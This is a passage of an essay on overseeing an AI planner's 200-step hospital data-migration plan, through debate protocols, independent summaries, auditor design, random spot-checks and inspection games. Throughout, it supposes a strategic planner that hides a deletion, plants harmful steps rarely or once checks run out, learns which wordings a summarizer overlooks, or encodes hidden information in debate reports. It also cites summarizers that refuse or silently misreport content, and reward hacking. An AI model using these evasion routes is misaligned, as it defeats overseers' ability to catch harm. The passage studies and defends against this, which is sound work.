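Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that uses a comparable amount of computing and keeps the prover's average gain from these bets close to zero. The extra computing in their bound grows as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each split. That is a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover would have to arrange 100 claims in many narrow levels. The proof shows only that such an estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the true answers, so training would have to find it another way.

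### Why true arguments have to be stable

An honest prover can also do badly on the same 100 claims. Suppose all of them are true, but a dishonest estimator says that one is false, without knowing which, and gives each a probability of 0.99. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion, but each probability is off by only 0.01. The honest prover can pick any claim and say its probability is too low, but it scores only 0.01 before the stake.

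The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. If a conclusion requires 100 subclaims to all hold, $\rho$ is 100, because an error in one randomly chosen subclaim makes each subclaim wrong only 1 percent of the time but always makes the conclusion wrong.

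Arguments that weigh many pieces of evidence do much better. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supportive studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to contain errors to overturn the conclusion, so $\rho$ is 4.

An honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average if it has a $\rho$-stable argument of $d$ levels and can answer the argument's claims correctly. For one level, that is 1/16 if $\rho$ is 4 and 1/10,000 if $\rho$ is 100. The limit on what a dishonest prover can earn holds whether or not its argument is stable, so the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If the only argument for a safe plan is unstable, the hospital may reject the plan, but an unstable argument doesn't make the hospital more likely to approve a harmful plan.

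This protection applies on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on a particular plan. It also assumes that the estimator knows what the prover knows. When a reader asked what would happen if only the prover knew where the flaw was, Irving replied that the two sides share the same heuristics in this setting, and that the result wouldn't hold for a stronger or very different prover. A strategic planner that has hidden a deletion knows where it is. The hospital would need an equally capable opponent with access to the planner's files and working notes as well as the finished plan.

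Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she called the paper title's claim to avoid obfuscation "a bit misleading". The original problem was to distinguish long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and a judge could always have stayed safe by rejecting both. She didn't think the protocol solved the original examples. Another commenter, Jacob Pfau, replied that the result should still change the minds of many people who hadn't seen the problem that way.

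The 2026 version keeps the title, although its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem under certain assumptions. It also corrects an error in the first version's main theorem caused by how the researchers had defined stability. Barnes's objection still stands for arguments in which every claim has to hold.

Brown-Cohen and Irving say a prover can replace such an argument with a stable one whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence. The hospital could accept that the scans survived if at least two of three checks pass: a comparison of file hashes, a count of scans for each patient, and a test in which radiologists open a sample. If all three checks agree, $\rho$ is only 1.5. But the checks aren't independent if they all rely on the same incomplete list of scans, because they will all miss the same files.

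### Objecting to the shape of an argument

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) make stability a rule that the opponent can enforce. The defender splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$, the defender loses at once. Otherwise the opponent draws a subclaim at random, with a higher probability for those that matter most, and the debate moves to that subclaim. This continues until a person judges a claim at the lowest level.

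In one example, a conclusion holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and the defender says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so a paper drawn at random from the 66 has at least a one in four chance of being one of them. The opponent therefore doesn't need to know which papers those are. If the defender instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, a single error would overturn it, and the opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

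Over $d$ levels, the protocol catches a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64, so 191 repeated debates are enough for a 95 percent chance of catching it. A reviewer with time for 20 steps can't handle 191 debates, but that number is far smaller than the roughly 970,000 lowest-level claims in a tree that splits 99 ways three times.

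This protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. The guarantee applies to every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgment comes from requested verdicts on individual claims. For the 100 claims that must all hold, a checker has to examine at least 80 to give the right answer at least 90 percent of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false. This count includes everything the opponent checks, so the reviewer needn't be the one who examines them.

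The rule is awkward for plans because one harmful step usually makes a plan unsafe. The claim that none of the 200 steps in the hospital's plan destroys data has a sensitivity of 200, so an opponent applying a limit of 4 would reject it even if it were true. Ordinary debate works better if the opponent can recognize a harmful step by reading it, because an AI can easily read 200 steps. Debate becomes difficult when the safety of a step depends on more facts than either AI can check, such as whether each of several million scans is also stored elsewhere.

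### Correct verdicts from selective arguments

A debate can also reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win in many ways. It chooses which true claims to present and how to frame and order them, and it can use this freedom to pursue a second goal.

In their mathematical example, a debater reports a series of probabilities and isn't penalized for small inaccuracies. The debater shifts each report slightly in one direction to convey information about an unrelated question. Each report reveals little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the debater still wins. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent look for a persistent shift across several rounds, which limits this tactic but doesn't eliminate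 it.

At the hospital, a planner could truthfully defend the move with examples that all make one storage supplier look good. The reviewer would be right to approve the plan but might later renew that supplier's contract for no good reason. The analysis measures how much information a transcript carries, but people may not act on all of it.

### Early tests with language models

Experiments with AI debaters have had mixed results. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with advice from a single AI that argues for one answer. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate worked better when the judge, a weaker AI model, was capable enough. An opposing AI may therefore not help much if the reviewer can't judge the step it points to.

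*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training on mathematics problems with a language model as the judge. When a single model trained on the judge's verdicts, its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. The researchers could detect the fall in accuracy because they knew the answers in advance, but a hospital that trains a planner on approvals has no answer key.

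In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in prover-estimator debate on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had designed the rewards to fit the theory.

### When there is no step to point to

Drill-down, whether by a person or an AI, works well when the flaw is in a specific step, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder, because anyone who opens that step and understands it can see the problem. It works badly when a plan has a hundred small risks and no step that looks wrong.

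An opponent's failure to find a flaw is reassuring only if it would probably have found one. Suppose one plan in five has a serious flaw and the opponent never raises a false alarm. If it finds 90 percent of serious flaws, its silence lowers the chance of a flaw from 20 to 2.4 percent. If it finds only 1 percent, as when the flaw is a single false claim among a hundred, its silence lowers the chance to 19.8 percent.

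The hospital could estimate this detection rate by planting known flaws in copies of old plans and counting how many the opponent finds. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a related idea, in which the opponent tests whether the defender can solve the kind of problem its argument relies on by giving it similar problems with planted solutions. This works for some kinds of problem and fails for others. The hospital's test would overstate the opponent's skill if a strategic planner hides flaws better than the staff do.

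The opponent should also be able to object that too many things have to go right, without naming the one that will go wrong. The planner could answer by changing the plan. In the example with 100 independent claims, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is false. If the hospital erases the old storage on the day of the move, and any failure means losing scans, with damage of 100, the expected damage is about 63. If the hospital keeps the old storage until staff have opened the scans in the new system, a failure is reversible, with damage of 5, so the expected damage falls to about 3, even though nobody knows which claim is false.

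## Summaries written by someone other than the planner

An opposing AI argues about the planner's account of its plan, but the hospital could also replace that account with an independent summary written by a program, another AI model or a person. The summarizer has to read the locked leaf steps, because the planner's headings may leave out a deletion.

| Summarizer | What it reads | What it produces | What it can't see |
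|---|---|---|---|
| Program | The commands in every locked step, and the current state of the systems | Counts and lists of what the plan copies, changes and deletes | The purpose of a step, the importance of a file, the effect of an unfamiliar script |
| Another AI model | The text of every locked step and of any script it runs | A description in ordinary language | Facts outside that text, and errors it shares with the planner |
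| Person | The same text, much more slowly | A description, with questions about anything that doesn't fit how the hospital works | Details they skim, and the state of systems they don't look up |

### When authors summarize their own results

Medical journals and drug regulators sometimes describe the same trials, and comparing their accounts shows how much can depend on the summarizer. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of antidepressant trials with the matching journal articles. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* explains that the FDA's list included every trial a company had registered in support of its drug, including those that journals never published.

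The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51 percent. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, 94 percent of the trials in the journals appeared positive. Of the 36 trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 were missing from the journals, and 11 of the other 14 were presented as positive. If every published article had agreed with the FDA, the missing trials alone would have raised the share of positive results to 73 percent. Favourable presentation accounts for the increase from 73 to 94 percent. A planner can likewise leave a harmful step out of the top level or describe it in reassuring words.

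Published trials also made the drugs look 32 percent more effective overall. For individual drugs, *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports effects 10 to 41 percent smaller in the FDA's data than in the published trials. The comparison doesn't show who was responsible, because journals may have rejected some negative papers and some authors may have preferred a different analysis in good faith.

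*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial, published in 2014, in which Boutron and colleagues tested whether an author's slant changes what readers conclude. Boutron's team took 30 cancer-trial abstracts whose authors had overstated the treatment's value, although the trials had found no significant benefit on any primary outcome. They wrote a neutral version of each, within 25 words of the original length, and hid the names of the treatments. In one abstract, they changed the conclusion that treatment A was "at least as effective" as its comparator to say that it was "not more effective".

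Clinicians and cancer researchers rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. The slanted versions raised their ratings by 0.71 points, even though they considered those studies less rigorous. The shift is modest, and it isn't due to tone alone, because some neutral versions restored results that the original had omitted. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* identified this kind of slant in the abstract's conclusions in 45 of 93 reports of heart trials without a significant primary result.

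### Counting what a plan will do

Software engineers already rely on automatically generated summaries of planned changes. Terraform, a tool made by HashiCorp, sets up servers, storage and networks from a file that describes what should exist. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that the tool compares this file with the current infrastructure, then lists the resources it would create, update or destroy. The list ends with counts, such as "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy" in HashiCorp's example. An engineer can save the plan and have Terraform carry out exactly those actions.

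Counts like these can reveal consequences that the person who made a change didn't notice. In sample output from KodeKloud's training notes, changing one setting from 2 to 3 forces Terraform to destroy a resource and build a new one. Terraform counts this as a deletion, though an engineer might call it a small adjustment.

In the same output, the one resource Terraform will update is a stored secret, and the tool prints "(sensitive value)" in place of its contents. The reviewer learns that something will change but not what. Terraform also can't fill in some values until it has run. A deletion adds one to the total whether it removes a test file or the only copy of a patient's scans, so the hospital's program should list the files as well as count them.

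Terraform can compute its counts because its files declare resources in a fixed format. An AI planner's steps may contain any command, and no program can predict what every possible script will do. The hospital's program therefore needs a category for unknown effects. For the group "retire the old storage", it might report 17 steps that only read or copy, two that delete files and one that runs an unrecognized script. The reviewer should treat that script as a possible deletion until someone has read it.

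A strategic planner that knows the program's categories can look for a harmful act that the program counts as harmless. For example, it could shorten the old storage's retention period from ten years to one day. The program would count one changed setting and no deletions, but the storage system would then erase the scans automatically. The hospital can add retention periods to the program's list of dangerous settings, but only if somebody thinks of them.

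### Asking another AI model

A language model could explain that the shorter retention period will erase the scans, but its summary may also be wrong, even if nobody is trying to mislead. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that dropped a quantity such as "75 percent of patients", or turned a past result into a general truth or a finding into a recommendation.

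DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The Claude models had the lowest rates, at most 20 percent. Asking for accuracy didn't help. When the prompt told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, its rate on medical abstracts was 60 percent, compared with 45 percent for a plain request. The newer models in the study tended to do worse than the earlier ones, so the fact that all of them are now old is a poor reason on its own to dismiss the result.

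Summarizing a plan in broader wording is dangerous when it leaves out a qualifier that would reveal a problem. "Copies the scans" is a short and nearly correct summary of step 31, but it omits the exception for scans in an outdated format, which the hospital would lose when it erased the old storage.

A summarizer may also replace a text's claims with its own beliefs. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents and asked 22 versions of language models to summarize them. The documents in each pair were identical except for one central claim, which agreed with the models' beliefs in one document and conflicted with them in the other. Every model version summarized the conflicting documents less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points, and larger models in the same family tended to have larger gaps.

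Some of these failures are harder to notice than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but when a document conflicted with its beliefs about health, science or social bias, it openly refused to write a summary 46.6 percent of the time. One version of the open model Tulu-3 reported the opposite of the document in 46.9 percent of such cases, without telling the reader. It had been far more faithful before its developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Database plans rarely touch sensitive subjects, so these rates probably overstate the problem at the hospital. But a summarizer that expects every migration to verify its copies might still describe a verification that the steps don't perform, much as agents in OverclaimBench restated flawed proofs in their correct form.

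The planner's wording can also influence the summarizer. Yun and colleagues gave Boutron's abstracts to 22 language models, and slant raised every model's rating of the treatment by more than it had raised the clinicians' ratings. Even models that were good at recognizing slant when asked about it gave higher ratings when the abstract was slanted. The slant also carried over into summaries. All 22 models rewrote the abstracts in plain language, and three of them then rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher from summaries of slanted abstracts than from summaries of the others. Slant affected these raters more than it had affected the clinicians, so the effect on human readers may be smaller. Yun and colleagues found that suitable prompts could reduce the effect of slant.

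The hospital can withhold the planner's headings and comments from the summarizer, as it might from an AI code reviewer. It should also withhold the planner's working notes. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports that agents' notes to themselves sometimes contain rules about permissions that the record contradicts. The planner would still influence the summary because it also wrote the leaf steps. For example, it can name a folder "duplicates" when the folder contains the only copies. Software could replace names with neutral labels before the summarizer reads the steps, but this would also hide helpful names.

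Instructions can limit what a summarizer asserts. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) extracts the action steps from coding agents' logs and has a model summarize the goal, the files explored, the edits and the overall path. The model must describe observable actions without inferring whether they were correct. Those summaries helped to predict benchmark scores and weren't meant for a reviewer, but the same rule would suit summaries that are, since "runs a comparison on the first 100 files" is more useful to a reviewer than "verifies the copies".

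The hospital can also require a step number and a quotation for every line of the summary, and have software confirm that the quotation appears in that step. This should catch many invented steps. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) found that unsupported claims were the main failure in 1,800 AI summaries of clinical trials. However, the check can't detect misinterpreted quotations or omissions.

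### Errors that two models share

A second model is most useful when it doesn't make the planner's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On a set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

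Models from the same company shared more errors, which is a reason to choose a summarizer from a different company than the planner's. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. The best available summarizer may therefore be among the most likely to repeat a capable planner's mistakes.

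Two studies reached different conclusions about whether it helps to have a different model check the work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model together found 56.7 percent. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from that model's ability and not from its independence. Song is the sole author and couldn't verify all the records for the original model, so the result needs independent confirmation.

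In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had some models propose quotations for or against 300 claims. Software checked each quotation, and another model, the auditor, judged what the quotation established without knowing which side had proposed it. The outcome depended heavily on which model was the auditor and hardly at all on which models proposed the quotations. But replacing the auditor with one from another model family didn't make the verdicts more accurate or more independent of those a single model reached alone. The models were small, and judging a quotation is easier than deciding what to include in a summary of a 200-step plan.

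Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence, leaving only unrelated passages. The models still reached verdicts on 7 to 14 percent of the claims, perhaps from memory. The hospital could run a similar test by deleting the verification steps from a copy of an old plan. If the summarizer still describes a verification, it is filling in a step that such plans usually include.

### What a person adds

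Reading all 200 steps would take a person ten times as long as the reviewer has to read. The hospital might accept that for a move it makes once a decade, but not for plans that arrive every day. The reader could be a database administrator, who would recognize the retention setting, or someone from radiology, who would know which scans doctors still open from the old storage.

Experts can summarize more carefully than models do. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of medical articles with summaries of the same articles that *NEJM Journal Watch* wrote for physicians. The AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalization, while the human ones didn't differ significantly from the original articles. Those experts were reading prose that other people wrote to be understood. Someone reading a list of commands is more likely to tire and may miss at step 200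 what they would have caught at step 20, as in the code review experiment on file order.

A human summarizer should write their account before seeing the planner's, because slanted abstracts influenced even cancer specialists. Splitting the plan among several people saves time, but it may mean that nobody has read both, say, step 31 and step 147.

### Reading the disagreements

The planner's own summary is still useful once the hospital has another, because the reviewer can look first at where the two differ. In the antidepressant data, anyone who compared the FDA's list with the journals would have found 22 unfavourable trials that were missing from the journals and 11 that the journals presented as positive. Those trials are worth examining first, regardless of whether the FDA or the journals were right about them.

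Differences between the two summaries are easier to find if both summarizers answer the same questions about each group of steps, such as what the group deletes, whether the hospital can reverse it and which earlier steps it depends on. If the planner reports no deletions under "retire the old storage" and the program counts two, the reviewer opens those two steps. If only the planner mentions a verification step, the reviewer checks whether the plan contains it.

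Suppose the planner's summary omits a deletion in one of the hospital's ten groups, and an independent summary includes it 80 percent of the time. In each of the other nine groups, the two summaries differ 10 percent of the time for some harmless reason. The reviewer has time to read one whole group, and picks at random from those where the summaries differ, or from all ten if none do. The reviewer then has about a 53 percent chance of reading the group with the deletion, compared with 10 percent without the second summary. If the independent summarizer tends to miss the same details as the planner and includes the deletion only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls to 16 percent.

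Settling differences between summaries by majority vote would be a mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put exam-style questions to 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, and a majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. But for 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, so some model had the correct answer in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong. A reviewer who investigates dissent could recover some of those answers. With 15 summarizers, though, at least one would disagree about almost everything, so two or three are more practical.

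Two summaries of a plan can agree even when the plan rests on a mistaken assumption. If a planner mistakenly writes "remove duplicate scans" above steps that delete the only copies, an accurate summary of those steps may still agree with the heading. Finding this error requires comparing the plan with what is in storage, as Terraform compares its file with the existing infrastructure. A program could do this by looking for a second copy of every file on the deletion list.

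### Who appoints the summarizer

A summarizer that depends on the planner's supplier for its work may become as biased as the planner. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were in that position. Factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system:

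1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. For 73 percent of plants, auditors had reported a reading just below the limit, where it would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant complied with the rules.

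The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones. Some false reporting persisted under the new system, where auditors put 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat measurements.

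Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They argue that each change needs the others. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to stay lenient even if someone checks the readings, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work. Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the estimated cost of taking all the readings, so many auditors had probably not taken them. The new fee averaged 45,000 rupees.

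At the hospital, someone other than the planner's supplier should choose the summarizer and decide whether to keep using it. If the summarizer is an AI model, its training should reward accurate descriptions, whether or not the reviewer approves the plan. It also needs enough computing time to read all 200 steps, or it may guess at the steps it hasn't read, as underpaid auditors did. Someone should also check some of its summaries against the steps.

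The hospital should also keep the summarizer out of the planner's training. If a planner is rewarded each time the summary of its plan is approved, it can learn which wordings the summarizer overlooks, even if the summarizer comes from another company and has no stake in the result.

More accurate audits also led plants under the new system to cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest cuts came from the plants with the highest readings, which also risked the harshest penalties. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had reason to take a bad report seriously.

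## Random spot-checks: the odds of detection and deterrence

In Gujarat, engineers repeated a random fifth of the pollution auditors' readings without warning the plants. The hospital's reviewer can do something similar once the planner has locked its 200-step plan. The hospital's software draws 20 steps at random, and the reviewer reads them in full. A strategic planner can't influence the draw, but a single harmful step will usually not be among the 20.

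### The chance of drawing a bad step

Suppose $k$ of a plan's $N$ steps are bad and the reviewer reads $n$ steps at random. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ possible samples, and $\binom{N-k}{n}$ of them contain no bad step. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

With one bad step this is simply $n/N$, or 10 percent at the hospital. With four, all of them have to fall among the 180 unread steps to escape:

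$$P = 1 - \frac{180 \cdot 179 \cdot 178 \cdot 177}{200 \cdot 199 \cdot 198 \cdot 197} \approx 0.35.$$

The reviewer also has to recognize a bad step after drawing it. The last column of the table assumes a 70 percent chance of recognizing each bad step drawn, independent of the others.

| Bad steps in the plan | Sample contains at least one | Reviewer recognizes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
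| 4 | 35% | 25% |
| 20 | 89% | 78% |

Seventy percent may be too high, since only 13.6 percent of Anthropic's paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. At that rate, the chance of catching a single bad step is 1.4 percent.

Sampling works well for measuring how often a fallible planner errs. If it gets 2 percent of its steps wrong and the reviewer reads 20 random steps in each of 50 plans, those 1,000 steps will contain about 20 mistakes. If the mistakes don't cluster in a few plans, the estimate will usually be within 0.9 percentage points of the true rate. A reviewer who recognizes 70 percent of mistakes would put the rate at 1.4 percent, but the hospital can correct for this if it has tested the reviewer on known mistakes. The hospital learns much less from sampling a single plan. Even if the plan has 26 bad steps, a random sample of 20 steps would include none of them about 5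 percent of the time.

A strategic planner can lower its risk of detection by planting harmful steps rarely. If it plants one in every plan, the reviewer has a 97 percent chance of catching at least one in 50 plans, even at 7 percent per plan. But it can behave perfectly in 49 plans and plant one step in the plan that retires the old storage. The 49 clean samples then give the hospital false confidence, and the spot-check lowers the expected damage in the last plan only from 100 to 93. The hospital can improve these odds by checking the most dangerous steps more often. It can also try to make the risk of discovery large enough to deter the planner from planting the step.

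### Reviewers who reject sound steps

If only one of the 200 steps is bad, the reviewer would need to read 190 of them to have a 95 percent chance of drawing it. Reading that many could do harm even with unlimited time, because people also object to steps that are fine.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse reviews in which the reviewer can accept a false claim or reject a true one. In their example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks one of the schedule's $J$ requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least $1/J$, however cleverly the AI argues. The organizer rejects the claim as soon as one check fails and accepts it after enough have passed. Each extra check makes the organizer less likely to accept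 a false claim but more likely to reject a true one.

Suppose the hospital's reviewer wrongly objects to 1 percent of sound steps, and one objection is enough to reject a plan. A flawless plan passes 20 spot-checks with probability $0.99^{20}$, or 82 percent, but passes 190 with probability $0.99^{190}$, or 15 percent. The hospital could require a second reader to confirm each objection. If the second reader errs at the same rates, independently of the first, 98 percent of flawless plans would pass even 190 checks. But the chance of catching a bad step when it is checked would fall from 70 to 49 percent, unless the first reader's explanation helps the second recognize it.

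Some checks cover more than one item at a time. Zhang and colleagues mention a test for whether two large tables of numbers were multiplied correctly. The checker multiplies the original tables and the claimed result by a random list of zeros and ones, then compares the two answers. Every entry can affect the comparison, so one round exposes any error with probability at least one half, and five rounds expose it with probability at least 31/32, or about 97 percent. In their example, a person can do five rounds reliably enough with less effort than redoing the whole multiplication would take. The example assumes how hard each task is for a person, and the paper's simulations used only language models.

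The hospital can check every file at once by comparing hashes of all the scans before and after copying. There is no similar shortcut for judging 200 different commands. Someone who reads step 147 in isolation may also lack the context to judge it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judgments varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. The software should therefore show each sampled step together with the steps it depends on.

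### When cheating stops paying

Let $G$ be what a planner gains if a harmful step slips through and $L$ what it loses if the reviewer catches the step, both compared with submitting an honest plan. If the reviewer catches it with probability $p$, planting the step earns $(1-p)G - pL$ on average. This is no better than honesty when

$$p \geq \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

The loss has to be at least nine times the gain at a detection rate of 10 percent, and more than 13 times the gain at 7 percent. If the hospital can impose a loss of only three times the gain, it needs a detection rate of 25 percent. To reach that rate, a perfect reader would have to check 50 random steps, and a reader who recognizes 70 percent of bad steps would have to check 72.

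Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for states that sign arms control treaties, and a version of it for passengers on Munich's public transport. A passenger who doesn't buy a ticket saves the fare but pays the fine if inspected. Fare dodging stops saving money on average when the chance of inspection reaches the fare divided by the fine, so if the fine is 20 times the fare, inspectors must check one passenger in 20.

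Avenhaus reports that Munich's figures roughly satisfied this condition. In theory, the fines should then have covered the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half of it. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before a check. A planner that could predict the hospital's draw, for example because the software reused its random numbers, would have the same advantage.

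Penalties for honest planners also weaken deterrence. Suppose a planner that submits a sound plan still has a probability $\alpha$ of a false alarm, which costs it $F$. In Avenhaus's model, the required detection rate rises to

$$p \geq \frac{G + \alpha F}{G+L}.$$

If the penalty for dishonesty is three times the gain from it, the hospital needs a detection rate of 25 percent to deter the planner. If one sound plan in five also triggers a false alarm, with a penalty of twice the gain, the required rate rises to 35 percent, because the planner has less reason to be honest when honest plans can be penalized too.

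### The inspection game

So far the detection rate has been fixed, but the hospital chooses how much to read, and reading costs money. Economists and mathematicians call this kind of conflict an inspection game. Suppose that reading all 200 steps costs the hospital 10 units and always exposes a harmful step. If a harmful step goes undetected, the hospital loses 100 and the planner gains 1. If the hospital catches it, the planner loses 3. Each cell gives the hospital's payoff first and the planner's second.

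| | Planner submits an honest plan | Planner plants a harmful step |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital reads every step | −10, 0 | −10, −3 |
| Hospital reads only the top level | 0, 0 | −100, 1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium both sides choose at random. If the hospital always reads every step, the planner is honest, and the hospital could save money by not reading. If the hospital never reads below the top level, the planner plants a step, and the hospital should start reading.

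The hospital reads every step with a probability $p$ that leaves the planner indifferent between its two choices:

$$-3p + (1-p) = 0, \quad \text{so } p = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The planner plants a step with a probability $q$ that leaves the hospital indifferent:

$$-10 = -100q, \quad \text{so } q = \tfrac{1}{10}.$$

The hospital loses 10 units per plan on average. Reading accounts for 2.5, and harmful steps that slip through account for the other 7.5.

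A harsher penalty doesn't help the hospital here. If the planner's loss rises from 3 to 9, the hospital needs to read only one plan in ten, but the planner still plants a step in one plan in ten, because that rate, $q$, depends only on the hospital's payoffs. The hospital saves 1.5 units on reading but loses the same amount because more planted steps go undetected.

In this game, the hospital reads a few plans completely, but it could spend the same time reading a few steps of every plan. Reading one plan in ten takes as long as reading 20 random steps from each, and is equally likely to catch a single planted step. If a plan contains four bad steps, sampling every plan is better because the sample has a 35 percent chance of including at least one, compared with a 10 percent chance that the hospital reads the whole plan. But reading whole plans is better for catching steps 31 and 147, which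 are harmful only in combination, because a sample of 20 contains both only about 1 percent of the time.

### Announcing the rate

The hospital does much better if it announces its reading rate in advance and keeps to it. If it commits to reading slightly more than a quarter of all plans, the planner's best choice is to be honest every time. The hospital reads about as often as before, but the harmful steps disappear, so its loss falls from 10 units per plan to about 2.5. With an advance commitment, the harsher penalty of 9 does reduce the hospital's loss, to about 1 unit per plan.

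von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves this for a general class of such games and credits the idea to Michael Maschler, who published it in 1966. The inspector announces the same rate it would have used anyway and gains, while the other side does no worse than before. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this inspector leadership. According to Avenhaus, it can also secure honest behaviour when inspections sometimes raise false alarms.

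The announcement has to be credible. After a long run of clean plans, a busy reviewer will be tempted to skip a reading, and a planner that predicts this has a reason to cheat again. Maschler and von Stengel imagine using a roulette wheel to decide when to inspect. The hospital's software can do the same job by selecting steps at random and withholding approval until the reviewer has opened all of them. The hospital should announce only the rate in advance, and reveal the selected steps after the planner has locked the plan.

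A fixed stock of inspections can also run out. In von Stengel's model, the inspected side sees each inspection and behaves honestly while any remain. Suppose the hospital can fully read only one of its next four plans, the planner would gain from planting one harmful step, and the penalty for being caught is three times that gain. Under the best schedule, the hospital reads each of the first three plans with probability 1/7 and the last with probability 4/7. It usually saves the reading for the end because the planner can safely plant its step once the reading is gone. Even so, there is a 3 in 7 chance that the hospital uses the reading early and the planner then cheats.

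The hospital can avoid this by drawing separately for each plan, so that past readings don't affect whether it reads the next plan. At a rate of 25 percent, it has a 26 percent chance of having to read more than one of the four plans, so it needs some spare reading time.

### More checks for bigger claims

The hospital doesn't have to check every plan at the same rate. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study a home exam in which students report their own scores, from 0 to 1, and the teacher can retest only a few of them. Anyone who reports a score of at most $\gamma$ gets the grade $\gamma$ without a retest. For a higher report $t$, the teacher retests with probability

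$$\frac{t-\gamma}{t+\xi},$$

where a student caught lying gets the grade $-\xi$. If $\gamma$ is zero, this is the deterrence condition again, with the reported score as the gain and $\xi$ as the loss.

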